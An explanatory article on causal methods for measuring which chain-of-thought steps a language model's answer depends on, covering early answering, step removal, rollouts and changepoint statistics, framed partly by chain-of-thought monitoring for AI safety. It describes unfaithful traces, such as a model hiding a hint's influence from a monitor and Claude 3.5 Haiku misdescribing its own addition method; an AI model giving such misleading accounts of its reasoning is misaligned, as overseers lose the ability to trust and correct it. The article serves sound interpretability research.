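# Measuring which parts of a chain of thought a model's answer depends on

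## What it means for an answer to depend on a reasoning step

A large language model can write out its reasoning before it answers a question. If asked how many pencils a shop has left, it may plan the calculation, multiply, subtract and check the result before giving a number. Some of those steps may not help produce the number. Researchers use several kinds of experiment to find out which steps matter, and the results often disagree, partly because "the answer depends on this step" can mean several different things.

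### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces both the reasoning and the answer.

Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer passes each token position through a stack of layers, and at each layer the position holds a long list of numbers, called its activations. Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position gathers information from that position and earlier ones, and the attention weight is the share it gives to each (researchers dispute whether these weights explain an output). Within one run of the model, information moves only from earlier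 layers to later ones. It can get back to an early layer only as a written token, which the model then reads as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that any long enough series of dependent calculations must pass through the written text. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from the fact that a model can do a short series, such as multiplying 3 by 12, inside its layers without writing down the result.

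The written working is usually called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got ordinary models to produce it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. One of their test questions was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models.

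Wei and colleagues also ran two controls that amount to an early causal test. In one, the examples led the model to write a row of dots in place of the working. In the other, the model wrote the working after the answer. Both did about as well as no working, so the gain required the model to write actual words before the answer.

Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write at length before answering. Here, the trace is the full text a model writes between the question and its final answer, and a step is one unit of the trace, usually a sentence.

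Much of the interest in measuring steps comes from AI safety. Korbak and colleagues want developers to run monitors, automated systems that read a model's trace and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. Steps that played no part in a decision give a monitor little information about it. Korbak and colleagues separate two reasons why a trace might be informative: the task may be too hard for the model to do without writing, or the model may tend to write its reasoning down. Only the first gives much assurance, because training can change a tendency. They therefore ask for measures of the "causal relevance" of traces, such as altering a trace and checking whether the output changes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds that a trace carrying no information beyond the prompt cannot help a monitor, and that recent models' growing ability to work without a trace already casts doubt on the future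 of monitoring.

### The pencil problem

In the invented example used throughout, a model receives the prompt "A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many pencils are left?" The model writes four steps and then answers 31.

1. Multiply the boxes by the pencils in each, then subtract the ones given away.
2. 3 × 12 = 36.
3. 36 − 5 = 31.
4. Check: 31 + 5 = 36, which is 3 boxes of 12.

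On a plain reading, the answer depends on step 2, since step 3 uses the 36. An experimenter who intervenes on step 2 could see any of the following.

| What the experimenter does | What the model might do next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 36 to 38 and lets the model continue | Writes "38 − 5 = 33" and carries on | 33 |
| Changes 36 to 38 and lets the model continue | Writes "36 − 5 = 31" without comment | 31 |
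| Changes 36 to 38 and lets the model continue | Writes "38 − 5 = 33", finds the slip in its check and corrects it | 31 |
| Changes 36 to 38 but keeps steps 3 and 4 as they were | Copies 31 from step 3 | 31 |
| Deletes step 2 and lets the model continue | Works out 36 again from the prompt | 31 |

Only the first row shows a load-bearing step, one whose stated content the model used to produce the answer. The other rows all end in 31 for different reasons, as the model may have recomputed the product, repaired an error or taken the result from a later line. We can't say whether the answer depends on step 2 without specifying what replaces the step and whether the later steps may change in response.

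Silent repairs like the one in the second row also occur in real traces. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a trace in which the model gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later adds up the perimeter with the correct value, 13, without mentioning the mistake. They point out that the faulty line may still matter as scaffolding, because it starts the model toward calculating a perimeter even though the number in it goes unused. So the presence of a step can influence an answer even when its content does not.

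Step 4 is different because it comes after the model has its result. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that across five reasoning models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model's trial answer first matched its final one. A check like Step 4 can change the answer only if the result is wrong.

### The causal graph

A causal graph makes these cases easier to distinguish. It has a node for each thing that can vary and an arrow wherever one thing can influence another. The simplest version here has three nodes: the prompt Q, the trace C and the answer A. One path runs Q → C → A, and another runs directly from Q to A. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) call the direct arrow from Q to A a shortcut.

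The shortcut is always available, because of how the model produces text. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the probability of a trace and an answer together as a product, which, with the instructions counted as part of the prompt, is

$$p(C, A \mid Q) = p(C \mid Q)\; p(A \mid Q, C).$$

The prompt appears in both factors. The model can still read the question when it writes its answer, so it doesn't have to get the answer from the trace. How much a given model relies on each has to be measured by experiment.

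Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, ran that experiment with GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model. They replaced the numbers in its traces with random digits, and separately added a misleading remark to the prompt ("I think the correct answer is ...") while keeping the trace the same. On GSM8K word problems, the corrupted traces cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, and the misleading remark had no effect. On additions of long numbers, corrupted traces cut accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while the remark cut it to 22.8%. The model seems to have relied on its trace for the word problems but bypassed it for the additions.

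Bao and colleagues sort such results into four graphs. In a chain, only the trace drives the answer. In a common cause, the instruction drives both the trace and the answer, and the trace is an after-the-fact explanation. In a full connection, the instruction and the trace both drive the answer, and in isolation, neither intervention has an effect. The sorting rests on significance tests, so a missing arrow means only that the experiment detected no effect, not that none exists.

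Tests on a whole trace do not show how the dependence is spread among the steps, as *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) observes. Showing that requires splitting the trace node into one node per step. In the pencil problem, the prompt then has an arrow to each of the four steps and to the answer, and each step has an arrow to every later step and to the answer, for a total of fifteen arrows. Each arrow may represent a strong influence or almost none.

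### Dependence, total effect and direct effect

The standard definition of causal dependence comes from the philosopher David Lewis. As Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, an event E depends on an event C if E would have happened given C and would not have happened without C. In a trace, the answer depends on a step if changing or removing the step would change the answer or its probability. Probability matters because models sample their tokens. If an edit to step 2 lowers the share of runs ending in 31 from 98% to 80%, the step had some influence even though the most common answer is still 31.

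The total effect of a step is the whole change in the answer when the step changes, including any change that comes through later steps. The direct effect is the part that remains when the experimenter holds a chosen intermediate variable fixed, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through that variable. Suppose a model solving the pencil problem reliably carries a wrong product forward, as in the first row of the table. Changing 36 to 38 in step 2 then has a large total effect, but it may have no effect when steps 3 and 4 are held fixed, because the model copies 31 from step 3. Both measurements are correct, so whether step 2 matters depends on which effect is meant. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines these effects formally, and under its definitions the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

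It is easy to measure a reasoning step's direct effect on the answer and report it as the total effect. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a long passage of thinking and then a tidier worked solution. On addition problems, replacing the thinking with random content changed accuracy from 99.6% to 99.4%, whereas replacing the worked solution with random content reduced it to 27.8%. The experimenters held the worked solution constant when they replaced the thinking, so they measured only the thinking's direct effect. The thinking may well have influenced the answer by shaping the worked solution, which this test could not detect.

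This confusion is especially likely with planning steps. Step 1 of the pencil problem contains no number that the answer could copy, and it can affect the answer only through the steps that carry out the plan. Bogdan and Macar make this point in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. A sentence can start the computation that leads to an answer without performing any of it, and a test that makes the model answer immediately will miss its effect.

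Strong dependence between each step and the next also does not establish that the answer depends on the first step. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. The same thing happens in the third row of the table. The error in step 2 leads to the correction, which leads to the answer 31, but the answer would also have been 31 without the error.

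### Necessary steps and sufficient sets

A step is necessary if the model does not reach the same answer without it. A set of steps is sufficient if those steps, given alone, let the model reach the same answer. A step can have either property without the other.

On easy problems, many sets of steps are sufficient. Step 3 alone is enough to get 31, and step 2 alone very likely is too. For any recent model even the empty set is sufficient, because the model can answer from the prompt alone. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only problems on which the model failed at least four times in five when it had to answer without a trace. They also dropped steps that simply state the answer, such as "The answer is 31", because a model can copy the answer from such a step, which shows nothing about how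 it was reached. They required the remaining set of steps to be text that the model might plausibly have written in response to the prompt.

### Dependence, faithfulness and plausibility

None of this settles whether a trace is a good explanation of how the model reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it represents the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, because the judge will believe the explanation. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because human judgement of it measures plausibility.

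Barez and colleagues give an example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which included a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the result, it described the standard method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

Causal dependence is narrower than faithfulness. Suppose the pencil prompt also contained a note that the owner counted 33 pencils left. The model might write 3 × 12 = 38 in step 2 and 38 − 5 = 33 in step 3, then answer 33 without mentioning the owner. If changing the 38 back to 36 returns the answer to 31, the answer depends on step 2. The trace is still unfaithful, because it omits the reason step 2 went wrong.

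Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found this pattern in a real model. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked out traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then moved the opening sentences of those traces into a prompt that had no hint. The model still shifted toward the hinted answer, usually in small steps as more sentences were added. The text of the trace therefore passed on the hint's influence and helped produce the answer, but a monitor reading it would not have learned about the professor.

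Jia and colleagues require a trace to be complete as well as necessary. A trace is complete if, once it is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer. A necessary trace can still be incomplete, so showing that an answer depends on a step does not rule out other influences on the answer.

### When two steps are each enough

Single-step tests can miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same result. Mueller illustrates this with another stock example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by Lewis's definition the shattering depends on neither. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

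The pencil trace contains the number 31 in both step 3, the subtraction, and step 4, the check. If an experimenter deletes either step, the model can still take the number from the other. An experimenter who removes one step at a time will therefore score both at zero, and may report that the model made no use of its trace. Removing both together could change the answer, although the model could still subtract 5 from the 36 in step 2. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that its own step-removal test will make a model's reasoning look decorative if the model reasons along several routes, each sufficient by itself.

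In a related case, preemption, the model has a backup way to get the same value. For example, it might copy 31 from step 3 when that step is present and recompute it from the prompt only when the step is missing. The model then got 31 from step 3 in the original run, but deleting the step doesn't change the answer.

The obvious remedy is to remove steps in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. Four steps have 16 subsets and fifty have more than a thousand trillion, so Nikankin and colleagues use a greedy search that tries removals one after another and keeps those that do no harm. Mueller also recommends the reverse test, which inserts a candidate cause where it was absent and checks whether the effect appears. Applied to traces, this test measures sufficiency, and steps 3 and 4 would both pass it.

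It is less clear how often exact overdetermination occurs inside models. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case among the internal components of a large language model, and thought that parallel causes usually add up, each contributing a measurable share. If reasoning steps behave the same way, each deletion will slightly lower the probability of 31, even when the final answer doesn't change, so an experimenter should record that probability to detect the effect. Overdetermination is more of a concern in written traces than in components, because traces visibly repeat content.

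## Choosing the traces, the steps and the measure of change

Before changing anything in a trace, an experimenter has to choose the questions, cut each trace into steps and decide what counts as a change in the answer. These choices limit what the experimenter can find.

### Which questions to use

A test can reveal dependence only if the answer might have been different. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give the example of a strong model working out whether a logical expression is true. If the model reaches the right answer from every restart point, a step that evaluates part of the expression scores zero, even though the step is logically necessary. They also found that traces on easy problem sets such as GSM8K contained an influential step less often than traces on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition.

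Researchers therefore filter their questions, but in different ways. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems. They chose ten problems that it solved 25–75% of the time and used one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Nikankin and colleagues required that the model fail at least four times in five without a trace and that the trace end in the correct answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept a trace only if the model answered wrongly without it and the full trace raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

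The filters select quite different questions, as four invented cases show.

| Solved without a trace | Solved with a trace | Bogdan and colleagues | Nikankin and colleagues | Scalena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 0% | 100% | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| 60% | 60% | Keep | Usually drop | Drop |
| 0% | 50% | Keep | Keep correct traces | Keep correct traces |

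The 25–75% filter ensures only that the outcome varies from run to run. It drops questions on which the model relies entirely on the trace and always answers correctly, and it can keep questions on which the trace doesn't improve accuracy. It suits experiments that regenerate the reasoning, because correct and incorrect answers both occur often enough to compare. The results cover only ten problems, in one band of difficulty for one model.

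Nikankin and colleagues' filter ensures that the model needs some reasoning, but their results cannot explain how wrong answers arise. Five attempts are also a rough check, because a question that the model solves 30% of the time without a trace still has a 53% chance of passing the filter.

Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their filter favours problems on which the trace is informative. In ordinary use, many questions need no trace, so more of the trace may come after the model has settled on its answer than they estimate. Their sample also cannot be used to estimate how often reasoning matters, because they selected for traces in which it does.

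Limits on length also skew the sample toward shorter traces. Nikankin and colleagues stopped generation at 8,000 tokens, and only 2,752 of their smallest model's 4,886 traces on one collection finished within that limit. Du and colleagues excluded their reasoning model's traces of more than 600 steps, which removed 19% of that model's traces.

Some studies analyse only part of each trace. Bogdan and colleagues ignore steps after the point where more than 98% of fresh continuations give the same answer. Nikankin and colleagues analyse only the shortest opening stretch that is enough for the correct answer. On one collection, this stretch averaged between 34% and 64% of the trace, depending on the model. They report important steps as a percentage of that stretch.

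### Where one step ends

A step could be a token, a sentence or a paragraph. Testing individual tokens locates an influence most precisely, but changing one token often has no measurable effect, because nearby tokens carry the same information. Nikankin and colleagues found that even a single sentence is often too small a change for the same reason, so they test sets of sentences. The traces in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so testing every token would take about 29 times as many comparisons as testing every sentence.

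Testing paragraphs takes less compute and is more likely to show an effect, but a paragraph may contain a plan, a calculation and a correction, and its score doesn't show which of them mattered. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences as a compromise, because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to merge separate pieces of reasoning. Sentences have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the pencil trace had read "3 × 12 = 36, so 36 − 5 = 31", one step would have held both calculations. Scalena and colleagues also point out that a model's answer may become fixed partway through a sentence.

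The rule for splitting a trace into steps also affects the results. Nikankin and colleagues end a step at a blank line, or at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or new line. If the numbering of the pencil trace were part of the text, this rule would cut it into eight steps, four of them only numerals such as "2." Those four would probably score zero, which would halve the share of steps that matter. Du and colleagues split their mathematics traces only at blank lines, so their percentages are not directly comparable with sentence-level ones.

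### What counts as a change

The simplest outcome to record is whether the final answer changed. This misses shifts in probability too small to change the answer, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge of their own test.

A stricter measure is whether the answer changes to the one that follows from the edit. Suppose changing 36 to 38 in step 2 should make the answer 33. If the model then answers 33, that is good evidence that it used the number, but an answer of 12 may mean only that the edit disrupted the model's reasoning.

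Experimenters can detect smaller shifts by recording the answer's log probability, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. This needs no repeated sampling, but it can exaggerate changes in the probability of unlikely answers. A fall from 2% to 0.02% lowers the natural logarithm by 4.6, while a fall from 98% to 80% lowers it by 0.2.

Log probability also depends on how the model writes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues avoided token probabilities because the same mathematical answer can take several forms, such as 5 + x and x + 5. Scalena and colleagues measured confidence on the first token of the answer and found that different answers, such as 49 and 420, can both start with the token "4". They discarded traces with such collisions, which were about 9% overall but 57% for one model on AIME problems.

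KL divergence compares all the possible answers at once. Suppose a less reliable model is solving the pencil problem, and the experimenter samples 100 rollouts from just before step 2 and 100 from just after it. A rollout is one complete continuation from a given point in a trace. From before the step, 50 rollouts end in 31 and 50 in 33. From after it, 90 end in 31 and 10 in 33. Writing p for the shares before the step and q for the shares after it,

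$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx -0.29+0.80=0.51.$$

Bogdan and colleagues put the two distributions in this order. The reverse order gives 0.37, so studies that use different orders report different numbers for the same data. If no rollout after the step ended in 33, the formula would divide by zero, and the experimenter would have to adjust the counts to get a finite score.

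Du and colleagues make two objections to KL divergence. First, it doesn't show whether a step made an answer more or less likely. If the step had moved the split from 50–50 to 10–90, making 31 less likely, the score would still be 0.51. Second, it counts shifts among answers other than the one being studied. If 31 stayed at 50% while 40 of the 50 rollouts ending in 33 switched to 29, the score would be 0.80. Du and colleagues prefer the difference in the share of rollouts that reach a chosen answer, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in the original example. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the step's advantage.

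The experimenter must then choose which answer to track. Suppose the model writes 3 × 12 = 38 and answers 33. That step lowers the probability of the correct answer and raises the probability of the answer the model gave. The first effect matters for improving accuracy, and the second for explaining why the model answered as it did. A test that tracks only correctness will miss a step that changes one wrong answer into another.

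### How much of the difference is noise

Two batches of rollouts will differ somewhat even if the step does nothing. With n rollouts in each batch and success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference, its typical random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

When both rates are near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.07 with 100 rollouts per batch and 0.10 with 50. With 100 rollouts per batch, a step with no effect will show a difference of more than 0.14 in about one test in twenty. The standard error is largest when the rates are 0.5, so the 25–75% filter selects the questions with the noisiest estimates.

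KL divergence also tends to come out too high, because it can't be negative and any random difference between batches pushes it above zero. If k answers are all fairly common, two batches of 100 samples from the same distribution will have a KL divergence of about (k − 1)/100 on average, which is 0.01 for two answers and 0.09 for ten.

*Thought Anchors* has a variant that keeps only the rollouts in which the model replaced the original sentence with one that has a different meaning. Bogdan and colleagues warn that its estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten such rollouts remain. With ten rollouts in one batch and 100 in the other, the standard error is 0.17.

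Small effects need very large samples. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of rollouts per batch needed to detect a difference δ four times in five, when both rates are near μ:

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\delta^2}.$$

At μ = 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.1 requires 392 rollouts per batch, and detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 1,600. With 50 per batch, the smallest difference an experimenter can detect equally reliably is 0.28.

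Testing more steps produces more false alarms. If none of the 144 sentences in a trace has any effect, testing each at the 5% level will flag about seven of them. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites work by Bigelow and colleagues showing that much of the apparent movement from token to token in such estimates is sampling noise.

### Pooling neighbouring steps

Du and colleagues pool rollouts from neighbouring steps instead of using the standard remedy for multiple testing, which demands stronger evidence from each step but also hides real effects. They sample 50 rollouts after every step and record the share that reach the chosen answer. They assume that this share stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, and they use an algorithm to find these jumps, known as changepoints. The algorithm penalises each changepoint, and they set the penalty so that it finds a changepoint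 in at most 2% of simulated series with no jump.

If the share stays level for 25 steps, those steps together provide 1,250 rollouts. The difference in share between two such stretches has a standard error of 0.02. Du and colleagues then keep a changepoint only if the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and the data are sufficient to locate it at a single step.

They compared this method with step-by-step tests on simulated series. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction in the second row is a common way to limit the share of findings that are false.

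| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.2 | Finds a jump of 0.3 | Flags a step in a flat series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test of each step | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| The same, with Benjamini–Hochberg correction | At most 1.3% | At most 4.8% | At most 33% | At most 0.2% |
| Changepoint method | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.01–0.04% |

On real traces, Du and colleagues selected steps using half of the rollouts and checked them on the other half. Between 97% and 99% of the changepoint selections were confirmed, against 10–36% of those from separate tests. The effects of the steps selected by separate tests also shrank to 15–59% of their original size on the second half. A ranking of the "most important" sentences based on separate noisy estimates will therefore tend to exaggerate the effects of the top-ranked sentences.

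The changepoint method assumes that the share changes abruptly, so it fails when the change is gradual. In simulations where the share climbed over five steps, it attributed the climb to a single step 81% of the time. Patterns that look like gradual climbs appeared in 2–13% of real series, most often in the reasoning model's traces. The method also cannot detect a change that lasts for only one step, such as an error that the next step fully repairs. Short traces give it few steps to pool, so it would be of almost no use on the four-step pencil problem.

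### What the tests cost

Sampling 100 rollouts for each of 144 sentences takes 14,400 rollouts. If the average rollout is about half the length of a 4,208-token trace, the model must generate about 30 million tokens to analyse one trace. Using 1,600 rollouts per sentence, enough to detect differences of 0.05, would take nearly 500 million tokens.

Removal tests can take far less compute. The experimenter deletes a step, keeps the rest of the trace and reads off the probability of the answer. This takes roughly one forward pass (one run of the model over existing text) per step. For the same trace, the model would read about 600,000 tokens and write almost none. Stopping the trace after each sentence takes about the same number of passes, although Scalena and colleagues consider even that too much computation for routine use on new traces. This kind of removal test saves compute because the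 model doesn't rewrite its later steps. It therefore measures a direct effect, while generating the 30 million tokens gives an estimate of the total effect.

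## Stopping the reasoning early

In early answering, an experimenter cuts off the chain of thought partway and makes the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer as it does with the full chain, it did not need the rest of the chain to reach that answer. The procedure varies little between studies.

1. Let the model write a full trace and an answer, and split the trace into n steps.
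2. Keep the prompt and the first i steps, and delete everything after them.
3. If the model is a reasoning model, add the marker that ends its thinking.
4. Add a phrase that elicits an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
5. Record the model's answer, or the probability it gives to the answer from the full trace.
6. Repeat for every i from 0 to n, and plot the results against position.

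*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls this series of answers an answer trajectory. The first answer, given with no steps kept, shows what the model can do from the prompt alone. Here is an invented trajectory for a weak model on the pencil problem.

| Text kept | Probability of 31 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | |
| Step 1 (the plan) | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| Steps 1–2 | 0.70 | +0.58 |
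| Steps 1–3 | 0.98 | +0.28 |
| Steps 1–4 | 0.98 | 0 |

The last column gives each step's score, which is its effect on an immediate answer when the earlier steps stay fixed and the later ones are absent.

The added phrase must leave the model no room to reason further. *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes a trial in which models could write freely after the cut. When the cut came very early, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept reasoning in its answer section, while gpt-oss-20b gave only an answer, as instructed. If a model keeps reasoning, an experimenter may attribute its answer to the short reasoning before the cut when it actually came from the reasoning after it. Many experimenters therefore open the answer box themselves, so that the model's next token must be part of the answer.

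### The original four tests

Early answering comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study at the AI company Anthropic that also ran tests with inserted mistakes, paraphrase and filler tokens. The study's main model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predates reasoning models. The model's reasoning traces averaged four sentences, compared with 144 in *Thought Anchors*, so the study's numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

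"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (Lanham et al., 2023) sampled 100 traces for each problem in eight multiple-choice collections and cut each trace short after each sentence in turn. It then plotted how often the model gave the same answer as with the full trace against how much of the trace was kept, and measured the area above that curve. An area of 0 means that cutting the trace short never changed the answer.

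| Collection | Area, early answering | Area, inserted mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
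| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three school science datasets. How often the trace changed the answer did not correspond to how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

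To insert a mistake, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. Changing 24% to 20% led the model to calculate that 6% of people own at least four. Since 6% was not an option, the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. In every collection, inserted mistakes changed more answers than early answering did. A likely reason is that the model carries the wrong value forward after a mistake, whereas it can still work out the right one from a shortened trace.

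The other two tests checked for benefits that do not come from the stated reasoning. In the filler test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace. Accuracy did not rise on any collection, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' earlier control. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "..." instead, citing evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. In the paraphrase test, another model reworded the opening sentences without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the new wording. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably did not carry hidden useful information.

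Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight collections, the trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, the trace also changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the sum was easier. They concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks, but the results show only that the trace changed the larger models' answers less often. A large model that can do a sum inside its layers will give the same answer with or without a trace, even if it uses the trace when there is one.

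### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues applied early answering to three recent reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They used two collections of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), one of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). If $p_i$ is the model's confidence after the first i sentences, the change at sentence i and the commitment boundary $i^*$ are

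$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \underset{1\le i\le n}{\arg\max}\ \Delta_i.$$

The boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. In the pencil table it is step 2, with a rise of 0.58.

Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, so that rise is evidence only if it is abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b, the median ratio of the largest rise to the second largest was 4.6 over 3,119 traces, while an even climb would give a ratio near 1. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its no-trace and full-trace values in every trace examined.

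The boundary's position depended mainly on the model family. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens in its trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

Their definition of confidence is not entirely clear. The main text defines $p_i$ as the probability of whichever answer the model favours at that point, while an appendix defines it as the probability of the first token of the final answer. These definitions can put the boundary in different places, because a confident guess that differs from the final answer raises the first probability but not the second.

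Many traces contained one or more "mid-guesses", confident answers that differed from the final one. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with a mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. Separate traces on the same problem shared most of their mid-guesses, which Scalena and colleagues take as a sign of genuine intermediate hypotheses. But some mid-guesses may just repeat the last number calculated. A model forced to answer right after "3 × 12 = 36" might output 36, and would do so in every trace that contains that line.

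### Corrupting the text on each side

Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction. They did this in two conditions, which the table lists with a third that they did not run.

| Text before the boundary | Text after the boundary | Same answer with 20% of numbers altered | Same answer with 50% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Deleted | 61% | 27% |
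| Intact | Altered | 95% | 72% |
| Altered | Intact | Not tested | Not tested |

They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer, and call it epiphenomenal. But when they altered the early text, they also deleted the later text, which the model might have used to recover, whereas when they altered the later text, they kept the early text, which was already enough to produce the answer. Some of the gap between 61% and 95% may therefore come from whether the model had unaltered text to use. They did not test keeping the whole trace in both conditions. That test would also be flawed, because the later text usually restates the answer and the model could copy it.

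The 72% figure also suggests that the later text has some effect. The intact opening was enough to produce the original answer in all the traces kept, yet altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was evidently still using that text. Early answering supports only the weaker claim that the model could have given the same answer without it.

Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless. They measured only the answer the model gives when forced to give one, and the later text might still help it judge its confidence or handle a follow-up question. Stopping early also lowered accuracy. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect when the answer had settled. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. Waiting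 for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Some of the loss comes from the probe firing before the answer has settled.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Estimates of how much reasoning comes after the answer depend on when the answer counts as settled. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts it as settled at the first point where the model, if made to stop and answer, is correct. Across four reasoning models and two mathematics datasets, 61–93% of the steps came after that point. In six of the eight model–dataset combinations, the median trace reached it after its first step.

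These figures probably overestimate how much of the reasoning is idle. A model can give the correct answer early by luck and then switch to a wrong one. The shortest opening included is also one step long, so a question the model could answer with no trace is counted as needing one step.

Zhai and colleagues also gave the shortened traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini. On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B could do without 91% of its own steps, but GPT-4o-mini could do without only 34% of them. They attribute the gap to Qwen3's affinity with its own writing style. Qwen3 could equally have computed the rest of the solution inside its layers, in which case the remaining text did not contain the answer.

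In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trace reveals the answer as soon as the model has it. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b: a forced answer, a probe, and a monitor that read only the text and could decline to guess. They call reasoning performative when forced answers and the probe predict the final answer much earlier than the monitor does.

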